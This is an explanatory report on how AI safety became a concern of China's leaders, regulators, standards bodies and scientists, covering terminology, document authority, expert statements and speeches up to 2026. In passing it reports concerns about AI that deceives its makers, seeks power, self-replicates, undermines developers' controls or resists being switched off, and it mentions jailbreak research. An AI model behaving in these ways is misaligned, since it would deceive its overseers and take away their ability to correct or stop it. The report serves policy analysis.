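# How AI safety became a concern of China's leaders, regulators and standards bodies

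## What "AI safety" means in Chinese policy, and which documents carry weight

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Before 2023, few people in China outside a small circle of scientists and policy advisers talked about the dangers of advanced AI. By July 2026, President Xi Jinping had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control and that governments must "forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). Regulators were by then writing rules for AI companions and AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), and officials were drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety.

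English reports alone make it hard to judge how much of China's concern about AI safety reflects a fear of catastrophe. Chinese officials use one word for several different worries, and the documents they publish differ widely in authority.

### The official bodies

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, holds study sessions at which its members hear an expert lecture and the general secretary speaks. The public normally sees only a summary, and the English version can be even less detailed. DigiChina, a translation and analysis project at Stanford University, noted this about the 2018 session on AI in *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). The Politburo sits above the larger Central Committee, whose plenary meetings issue the Party's main policy decisions.

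On the state side, the National People's Congress is the legislature, and its Standing Committee passes laws between the yearly sessions. The State Council, led by the premier, is the cabinet. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content, data and AI services. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing, telecoms and software, and its research academy, CAICT, studies and tests AI systems. Most Chinese AI safety standards come from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the CAC's guidance. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, writes no AI standards, but its minister has spoken on AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

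### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) borrows the rule of thumb that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security the harm its surroundings may do to the system. Zhao argues that Chinese engineers know the difference but have no fixed terms for it. Suppose a carmaker claims that its self-driving system has a safeguard for every identified hazard. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. The attack is a security problem, but it invalidates the safety claim. Reviewers who see it described only as an "*anquan* problem" may re-check the list of hazards and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao proposes using another word, *anbao* (安保), for security in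 new papers and engineering documents. The proposal would not rename existing laws and standards, so official texts would stay ambiguous even if engineers adopted it.

Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" in the title of a national standard on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The Chinese title, 网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, uses *anquan* twice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese policy texts, chose "security" the first time, in "Cybersecurity Technology", and "safety" the second, in "Basic Safety Requirements". "Basic Security Requirements" would be just as correct, but it would lead an English reader to expect a text about hackers. Neither translation makes the main subject clear. According to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*,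 the draft deals with some cybersecurity problems but mostly with content to which the Party objects.

The standing official formula for the AI that China wants, 安全、可靠、可控, has the same ambiguity. It is usually translated as "safe, reliable and controllable". The formula predates the recent alarm and was already in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, available in English as DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). Xi used it at the Politburo's 2018 study session, according to the news site dbw.cn (2018), and again at the April 2025 session, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, prefers "safe/secure" for the first word. He observes in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that for years the context pointed more to national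 security and sovereign control over AI than to how the systems themselves behave.

"Controllable" is no more precise. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference that it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, among other things. The formula on its own is therefore poor evidence that a speaker is thinking of runaway AI.

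Official English does not settle the matter either. The English text of Xi's 2026 speech uses "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. The second point of the English summary from China's State Council (2026) uses only the first phrase, which omits "safe". Anyone basing an argument on the difference needs to check the Chinese text to see whether Xi or his translators introduced it.

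In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) try to determine what *anquan* usually means by measuring which words appear near it. They took policy texts from 2023 to 2025 from China, the United States and the European Union, and scored how much more often two words appeared within the same 15-word window than chance would predict. A score of 0 means no more often than chance, and 1 means the two words always appear together. In the Chinese texts, the words with the highest scores for *anquan* were "stability" (0.24), "testing" (0.23) and "rights and interests" (0.23). The highest-scoring word for "safety" was "robustness" (0.38) in the American texts and "health" (0.52) in the European ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that *anquan* in practice means maintaining social order.

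The counts look too small to support that conclusion. Each use of a word is counted in 15 overlapping windows, and "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, so the American result may well rest on a single sentence. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, or about nine uses, and "testing" scores almost as high. Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts are not the same as enforcement. It is safer to say only that Chinese drafters put *anquan* next to both social stability and technical testing, often in the same documents.

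### Three concerns under one name

In a Chinese text about AI the word can point to content security, to the safety and cybersecurity of applications, or to frontier risk.

Content security means keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of what an online service or model produces. Much of what Chinese regulators call AI safety is content security. The generative AI standard lists 31 risks, and the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and censorship, notes that violations of "core socialist values" come first. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample test questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The list also includes non-political risks, as did earlier requirements for generative AI, in which CSET found algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement,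 all familiar concerns abroad. Sheehan reports the same mixture in the CAC's first AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations" to stop the spread of material that was politically sensitive or that infringed people's economic and social rights.

The safety and cybersecurity of applications concerns everyday engineering problems, such as a chatbot that invents facts, a car that misreads the road, or a model that an attacker tricks or poisons with bad data. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, thinks China still focuses on these problems and places only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general systems on which companies build their products.

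Frontier risk means severe danger from the most capable AI systems, chiefly loss of human control and help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Explicit wording is the best sign that a text is about frontier risk, though even 失控 ("loss of control") has to be read in context. Arcesati notes that Xi was discussing future technologies in general when he used the term in a warning at a Politburo session in January 2026, and that the July speech was his first known use of it for AI.

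A single document can cover all three meanings of "safety". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated part of a 2025 CAICT report in his newsletter ChinAI and rendered the key term in its title as "AI Safety/Security". People from CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and an industry alliance wrote the report. It cites research on "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its own rules, and gives test results in which all fifteen models invented facts more than 10 per cent of the time. It also reports that a news platform blocked over 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content. It lists "value alignment lapses", in which a system's aims differ from those of its makers, among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models. Quoting only that last item would make the report sound like a warning about runaway AI. Outside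 observers disagree about whether Chinese and Western "safety" mean the same thing, and selective quotation of this sort gives both sides apparent support.

### Which documents bind

The table runs from the greatest political authority to the least.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | The general secretary or another top leader | Nobody in law; officials in practice | Party superiors, through discipline and promotion |
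| Central Committee decision | The Central Committee | Party bodies and, through them, ministries | The Party leadership |
| Five-year plan | The National People's Congress, on the Party's proposal | Government departments | The State Council and higher levels of government |
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone | Regulators, police and courts |
| State Council regulation | The State Council | Everyone within its scope | Regulators and courts |
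| Ministry measures (办法) | One or more ministries or regulators | Companies and people in the field they cover | The issuing bodies |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Anyone who makes, sells, imports or provides the product or service | Regulators and courts |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards administration | Companies that declare they follow it; others when a regulator relies on it | That regulator; courts in civil cases |
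| Technical document | A committee or institute, such as TC260 or CAICT | Nobody | Nobody |

The first three rows rank above the rest because ministries take their assignments from them, although no statute sets this order. Chinese law allows for it by placing all legislation under Party leadership. A speech does not legally bind companies, but they can still read it for hints. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, describes officials at the 2026 conference speaking in careful phrases that companies will interpret and may profit from following.

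The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the order of the next three. Laws outrank State Council regulations, and both outrank ministry rules, the class to which "measures" belong. Only a law may define a crime or take away personal freedom, so no regulator acting alone could make reckless AI development a criminal offence. A ministry rule must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, and it may not add to people's duties or cut their rights without grounds in one of these. The State Council can change or annul ministry rules. When a subject falls to several departments, they either issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation.

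Standards fall under a separate statute, the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which requires companies to follow mandatory standards and forbids them to make, sell, import or provide anything that doesn't meet them. Violators face civil liability and administrative penalties, and criminal charges in serious cases. The state only "encourages" the adoption of recommended standards. SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*, a guide for European business, therefore classes all standards except mandatory national ones as voluntary.

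Recommended standards are voluntary on paper but can bind companies in practice, for two reasons. A company that publicly declares it follows a standard must then meet it, and is liable if it does not. The stronger reason is that a regulator can require companies to meet a recommended standard to get a permission they need. The China Media Project reports that a company must file a generative AI model with the CAC before it can legally launch it, and that the model must pass the CAC's standards. A recommended standard, though in the second-lowest row of the table, can therefore keep a product off the market, which no speech by Xi does directly.

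### Four questions for any new item

1. Who said it?
2. Does it bind anyone?
3. Which of the three concerns does it name?
4. Did anyone have to act differently afterwards?

The Central Committee's Third Plenum, the July 2024 meeting that set economic and social policy for the following years, called on the Party to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. Sheehan's more direct translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds much more like a promise of rules. The Central Committee is one of the highest authorities in China, but the clause binds only officials, not companies.

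Sheehan infers from the clause's position that the drafters were concerned with large-scale threats to the public, not censorship. The clause comes in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety and directly after cybersecurity, while generative AI content is mentioned briefly elsewhere. His inference is sensible, but later commentaries made the concern less clear. An official explainer covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology". The clause does not answer the fourth question, because it is an instruction to build something, and only later rules and institutions can show whether anyone did.

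The generative AI standard, by contrast, comes from the standards administration, which ranks far below the Central Committee, and is formally only a recommendation. It mainly concerns content. Yet it changes what companies do before a launch, since they have to assemble test questions and run their models through them. Its effect beyond that is less certain. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of the final text, expresses doubt that anyone can enforce the stricter measures, because companies in the industry compete so fiercely and replace their models so fast.

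## Scientists and policy advisers who raised the issue first

### Early warnings, 2015 to 2022

In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article on whether a machine "superbrain" could surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier, since machines could run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves. He hoped people would one day merge with such a system, but said it remained to be seen whether humanity would meet "angels or devils". The article is the earliest of the Chinese texts discussed in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior figures in the field.

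Huang and six co-authors followed in 2021 with a paper in a Chinese engineering journal on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The co-authors included Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Lab, a state laboratory with close military links (Elmgren and Guest 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*). They trace the danger to models nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to "uncontrollability of consciousness". The paper offers no workable research plan, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes its discussion of remedies as confused. "Consciousness" sometimes means a human-like way of learning that would make AI easier to understand, and sometimes a tendency to escape control. The co-authors also recommend evolutionary algorithms for teaching AI human values, then call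 the approach extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of AI research in China, was more concerned with the present. In a 2022 speech he said people had expected to lose control of robots only once robots became as intelligent as humans, yet "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was referring to neural networks that behave unpredictably and to deepfake fraud. He has since warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a "subjective consciousness". Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has some commercial reason to stress the problem.

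The policy adviser Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work in 2019 on principles that called for AI to be safe and controllable. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired the science ministry advisory committee that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) find that these norms were the first significant appearance of such concerns in Chinese policy, and that the concerns had previously circulated among a small group of scientists since the late 2010s.

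### Joint statements with foreign scientists

Chinese scientists began signing international warnings in 2023. Most of the warnings came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings led by computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada.

| Statement | Date | Chinese signatories include | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute open letter | March 2023 | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi | Pause work on models beyond GPT-4 for six months |
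| Center for AI Safety statement | May 2023 | Zeng Yi | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
| IDAIS, Oxford | October 2023 | Andrew Yao | Coordinate safety research and governance worldwide |
| IDAIS, Beijing | 2024 | Andrew Yao | Ban AI that can copy or improve itself unaided, seek power or deceive its makers |
| IDAIS, Venice | September 2024 | Andrew Yao | Make developers show their systems will not cross such red lines |
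| IDAIS, Shanghai | July 2025 | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, and fund research on AI that is safe by design |

Yao signed the first three IDAIS statements, according to the list at *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Xue signed two of them, and he and Yao both contributed to a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks. The Venice statement, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, adopts the red lines from Beijing. The Shanghai statement was more urgent. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future, while this one said some existing systems already showed the ability and inclination to undermine their makers' controls. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes safety discussions, has a stake in the statement because its chief executive also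 signed it.

The signatures come from a small group. Because the wording was a compromise with foreign colleagues, the signatories' own statements are better evidence of their views. Yao, a Tsinghua professor, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was a new species many times more powerful than people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In 2025 he said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

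Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in the short and long term. In an April 2026 discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from posing catastrophic risks. Xue, on the same panel, complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented. MIRI, an American research institute, compiled these remarks to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the collection leaves out skeptics.

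Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, joined the public debate later. At the 2024 Shanghai conference he presented his "45-degree law", which holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a 45-degree line on a graph. The accompanying paper sorts safety techniques into three layers. The lowest covers basic training that makes a model roughly follow human wishes, the middle covers methods for inspecting and correcting the model, and the highest covers methods for getting it to reflect on its own values. Some items in the scheme, such as reliable human oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, are still research goals. Zhou's laboratory does a good deal of safety research. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also state-backed, does much less, despite Huang's long record of warnings.

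### Experts who doubted the danger or ranked it low

Experts who worry about AI disagree about how soon AGI will arrive and what to do about the risks. In the same 2022 speech, Zhang dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. Huang has mostly expected AGI around 2045. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but later said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said in February 2025 that AGI might come fairly soon or take a very long time, but concluded that there was still a long way to go.

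In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, published the clearest low ranking of loss of control over AGI. Its 58-page report assesses each risk by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because, although the harm would be very severe, it is unlikely soon and the technology is immature. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at "medium", because they are much more likely. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, points out that the report does not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had publicly warned of it in July.

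Other scholars want the state to prepare for the worst case now. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that the State Council should have the power to suspend the development or use of AI systems that threaten human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He would add this power after China passes a general AI law, and he concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs such a law now.

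### How experts reach officials

In China, academics often advise senior officials, and university presidents are generally Party officials. Xue chairs the science ministry's committee, on which Zeng also sits, and is an outside adviser to the State Council. Fu has former colleagues in the foreign ministry. Huang and Zhou lead state-backed laboratories, and Zhou also chairs a standards group. Huang is a vice chairman of an AI committee at the China Cyberspace Security Association, alongside Qiao Yu of Zhou's laboratory. The committee's first chairman was the deputy head of the national internet emergency centre, according to ijiwei's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*.

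Scientists' most direct route to China's leaders is a lecture to the Politburo. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave one at its April 2025 study session on AI. Three months later he warned in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI had found no earlier public remarks by him on the subject. His lecture is not public, so it is unclear whether he gave the Politburo the same warning; he may have developed the point afterwards. Official accounts of private meetings also reveal little. When Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Shanghai's Party secretary, a Politburo member, in July 2025, the published summary mentioned balancing development with safety but named no particular risk.

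A public statement by a Chinese expert is also harder to interpret than one by a Western scientist. Prominent people avoid contradicting the Party, and some repeat messages it has given them. Zeng's *Global Times* article on the 2026 Shanghai conference, *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*, mostly praises China's approach to governance. But experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that their warnings are not a show for foreigners, because many come from speeches that were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. Some speakers may still care more about looking far-sighted than about the risk itself.

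The dates and posts above show that officials could have heard the idea of catastrophic risk from these experts by 2021 at the latest, but not that they adopted it. An official using an expert's particular idea would be better evidence, and there is one clear case. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, praised Zhou's 45-degree law in a July 2025 speech as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. A second possible case is much weaker. In July 2026 Xi said AI must be "always under human control", the same words in English as the norms from Xue's committee five years earlier. But the phrase is common, and Hinton had said much the same to science ministry officials in 2025.

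### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The experts' most visible achievement is an organisation. At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. China signed the summit's closing declaration. Other governments followed with their own institutes, and in May 2024 several governments, not including China, agreed to link theirs in a network.

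In June 2024 Chinese speakers at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July the Third Plenum called for a system of AI safety oversight, and some took this as a sign that the leadership might support an institute. Several groups then competed for the role. A Shanghai body appeared in July and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance in September, along with websites that claimed to represent a national institute. That month Zeng also showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions of the international network's first meeting, held in San Francisco in November, but China was not one of the network's ten members.

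A website for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) went online shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the site was only in English, had many broken links, and named ten experts but no director. Xue presented the association in Paris on 11 February as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the country in dealings with other countries' institutes. The official English name puts "Safety" before "Development". The Chinese name has the opposite order, as does *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by the Institute for AI International Governance, the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads. The Chinese name also calls the body a "network", which describes it better than "association".

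CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number it uses
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
- BAAI
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also under the industry ministry

Neither Zeng's Beijing institute nor the rival Shanghai body is on the list. CCID is the surprising choice, because it deals mainly with industrial development and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to provide support services, or to argue for development against the members who worry about safety. They also think the network structure let the government avoid choosing one of the competing institutions over the others.

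The document handed out in Paris went further on catastrophic risk than most Chinese policy texts of the time. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. The Chinese version also mentions catastrophic and existential risks, so they were not added for foreign readers. However, it calls only for early warning about such systems and does not mention thresholds, which would require someone to decide in advance what level of danger is unacceptable.

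Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA in June 2025. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA also appeared to have no mandate to test models, though members such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory run their own tests. The three researchers described the same situation later that year in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers.

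Since its launch, the association has mainly held meetings. In July 2025 it organised a session on development and safety at the World AI Conference, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on safety. At that session, Huo became the first official to confirm publicly that CnAISDA had government support, and companies renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments. In July 2026 the association held a closed evening discussion in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including foreign delegates and diplomats. Yao named three kinds of risk there: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. He also presented new safety tests, but a Tsinghua team had developed them. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), CnAISDA plans to do research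 on evaluation, promote standards and keep up its foreign contacts. The account does not mention any staff, money or power over companies.

Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mostly to gain a place in international discussions, whatever its founders believed. The association's design supports this view. If the government had mainly been worried about dangerous Chinese models, it would have had reason to give the association testers and access to those models. If it wanted a partner for foreign institutes, a network and an English website could be enough.

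### The World Internet Conference report

Another group of experts worked through a forum closer to the regulator, the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises every year in Wuzhen. In November 2025 the conference's AI committee released *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. China Daily (2025) had reported on a seminar about the outline in June. About 40 experts contributed to the report, including staff of CAICT, BAAI, Alibaba Cloud and the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the country's domain names.

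The report warns that advanced AI could endanger international security "and even human survival", through weapons misuse or through loss of control as systems approach superintelligence. Only a few countries take part in joint testing of the most capable models, and the report proposes a wider system centred on the United Nations, in much more specific terms than the usual call for "controllable" AI. Governments would first agree on which risks could threaten human survival, and would jointly restrict the use of AI in work on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They would share testing tools so that one country's findings could alert the others. If a test revealed a catastrophic risk, they could use an emergency procedure to suspend experiments and stop the release of a model.

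*AI Safety in China #24* suggests that the report could influence the CAC because the regulator is close to the conference. There was little sign of such influence at the time, as the official summaries of the 2025 opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Zeng's group continued its work, and in March 2026 more than 50 experts discussed the outline of a second report, which World Internet Conference (2026) described as part of a planned annual series.

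At the next Wuzhen summit, in November 2026, Premier Li Qiang called for preventing the loss of control and abuse of technology, according to World Journal's *烏鎮峰會／李強提AI治理提倡議 反對構建「數位鐵幕」* (2026). Within a year, a concern that experts had raised in a committee report had reached the summit's opening speech. Li may have taken it from them, but Xi had spoken of loss of control in July, which would be enough to explain Li's remark.

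## What China's leaders have said, from 2018 to 2026

At Wuzhen in November 2026, Li Qiang warned of loss of control, a term that, as far as outside observers know, Xi had first applied to AI only four months earlier. But Xi had been telling officials to guard against the risks of AI since 2018, and many phrases in his recent warnings are years old. Identifying what was new in 2026 requires comparing the wording, in Chinese where possible.

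The table lists the main statements. Some are public only as summaries. Officials chose what to include in these, so a phrase that looks new may have been used before but left out of earlier summaries. Entries without Chinese text are based on news reports or commentary.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Key phrase | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi, Politburo study session | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控: "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable" | Summary |
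| October 2023 | Xi, Global AI Governance Initiative | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下: "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Full text |
| July 2024 | Central Committee, Third Plenum decision | 建立人工智能安全监管制度: "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" | Full text |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier, World Economic Forum in Davos | A driver needs working brakes before accelerating | News reports of the remark |
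| April 2025 | Xi, Politburo study session | 前所未遇风险挑战: "risks and challenges never met before" | Summary |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang, World AI Conference | Balancing development and security "urgently requires further consensus" | News reports |
| October 2025 | Central Committee, proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan | 加强人工智能治理: "strengthen AI governance" | Full text |
| January 2026 | Xi, Politburo study session | 失控: "loss of control", said of future technologies in general | Summary |
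| 24 June 2026 | Li Qiang, "Summer Davos" in Dalian | "losing control of technology and ethical lapses" | News reports |
| July 2026 | Xi, national science and technology conference | More on AI safety than usual, in Xiaomeng Lu's reading | Official news report |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference | 防范失控的措施: "measures to forestall loss of control" | Full text in Chinese and English |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security, magazine article | 直接威胁我政治安全: "directly threaten China's political security" | Full text |
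| November 2026 | Li Qiang, Wuzhen summit | Prevent the loss of control and abuse of technology | News reports |

### Warnings before 2026

At the October 2018 session Xi talked mostly about how China could take the lead in AI. He also told officials to study and guard against its "potential risks" (潜在风险), to protect the people's interests and national security, and to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. In the published summary he names no particular danger. Party writers were still using the passage in June 2026, when *Escorting High-Quality AI Development with High-Level Security*, a *People's Daily* essay, opened by calling AI a key variable for national security and then quoted Xi's line on potential risks.

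Xi was more specific in October 2023, when he announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a set of principles addressed to other governments. The initiative says that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee and that its governance affects the fate of all humanity. It calls for governments to test systems according to their level of risk and for developers to always keep AI under human control. It also calls on countries to stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups from misusing AI. The Chinese wording of the clause on human control is identical to that in Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026.

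The Third Plenum in 2024 gave officials the domestic task of setting up the oversight system discussed earlier. Six months later at Davos, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science and technology, compared developing AI to driving, saying that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Ding was presenting safety as something a country needs to develop AI quickly, and later statements by Chinese officials mostly follow the same logic.

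At the April 2025 study session, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities, risks and challenges. He called for laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines, and for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He had not given such a detailed list of safety measures in 2018. Xinhua's English summary, however, begins with his calls for China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on its own technology and put practical applications first.

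Commentators named specific risks where Xi had spoken generally. In *How to Firmly Grasp the Initiative in AI Governance*, an opinion piece for the news site Huanqiu, Zhang Xin quoted Xi's line on unprecedented risks and listed biased algorithms, misuse of data, loss of privacy, deepfakes, job losses, ethical lapses "and even" loss of control of technology (技术失控). This last term therefore appeared in mainstream commentary on Xi's remarks before Xi applied it to AI himself.

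Li Qiang's opening speech at the 2025 World AI Conference was milder. He said that the risks of AI had drawn wide attention and that society still had to agree on how to balance development and security. According to SpaceDaily, he also promoted open-source development and announced a new international body for cooperation on AI.

In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The proposal calls for stronger AI governance and repeats Xi's list of laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines. In the sentence before that, the committee tells officials to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications and to use AI across all industries. A separate passage on national security lists AI with biology, space and the deep sea as new fields in which China should build up its capacity to protect itself. Chen Yixin later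 cited the plan in support of his own proposals, and Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news site, introduced his article as a call to carry out the plan's reforms of the national security system.

### How "loss of control" reached the leaders' speeches

Xi's January 2026 warning covered future technologies in general, so it is unclear from the summary whether he had in mind AI, gene editing or some other technology. Early in the same year he spoke specifically about AI to ministers and provincial leaders, and emphasized growth. According to a blog essay by the commentator Zhao Minglan, he called AI an epoch-making change comparable to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and pressed for Chinese technology that did not depend on foreigners. An opinion blog is a weak source for a leader's words, but these fit the published record. When Xi spoke in Shanghai in July, he again began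 with the same three technologies.

At a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian on 24 June 2026, Li Qiang credited AI with making innovation more efficient, then said that "we cannot ignore increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses". He added that there could be serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace. AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026) presents this as a warning about AI, and the context supports that reading, although Li's words cover technology in general. Loss of control and ethical lapses are also the last two items on Zhang's list, which suggests that Li was using a stock pairing. Much of the rest of the speech was about the economy.

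Even when a speaker is clearly talking about AI, a reader can't tell from the word 失控 exactly what he fears. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy looked for an AI-specific definition in Chinese writing and found none, so their *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) starts from the ordinary meaning. In ordinary use, the word may mean that something stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to steer and manage it. A delivery robot that ignores a red light would fit the first description. A system that resists being switched off would fit both, and only this second case resembles what Western researchers usually mean by loss of control.

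### Xi's Shanghai speech, 17 July 2026

Vaid (2026) noted in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* that Xi had never attended the World AI Conference in person before. Outsiders could also read the whole speech, because the government released it in Chinese and English the same day. The overseas edition of the People's Daily (2026) printed the Chinese text a day later.

Xi began with the benefits of earlier inventions, then asked four questions. How should people get along with machines that have begun to think? How can people ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions? How can governance keep up with technology that challenges ethics? And how can everyone benefit when the divide between countries is widening?

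Xi then gave four recommendations. The first was open and innovative development, and the second was to "strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable". The other two were about respecting different civilisations and about global governance. Under the second, Xi called for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity" and asked governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously. He said they should build legal systems, set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent misuse, and keep AI under human control. He mentioned "loss of control" only once, near the end of the speech and outside the four recommendations, when he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against it.

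The official English departs from the Chinese at several points that matter for judging how strongly Xi spoke.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 内生和衍生风险 | risks arising within AI and risks derived from it | "inherent and secondary risks" |
| 推动构建 | promote the building of | "put in place" |
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | give equal weight to development and safety/security | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
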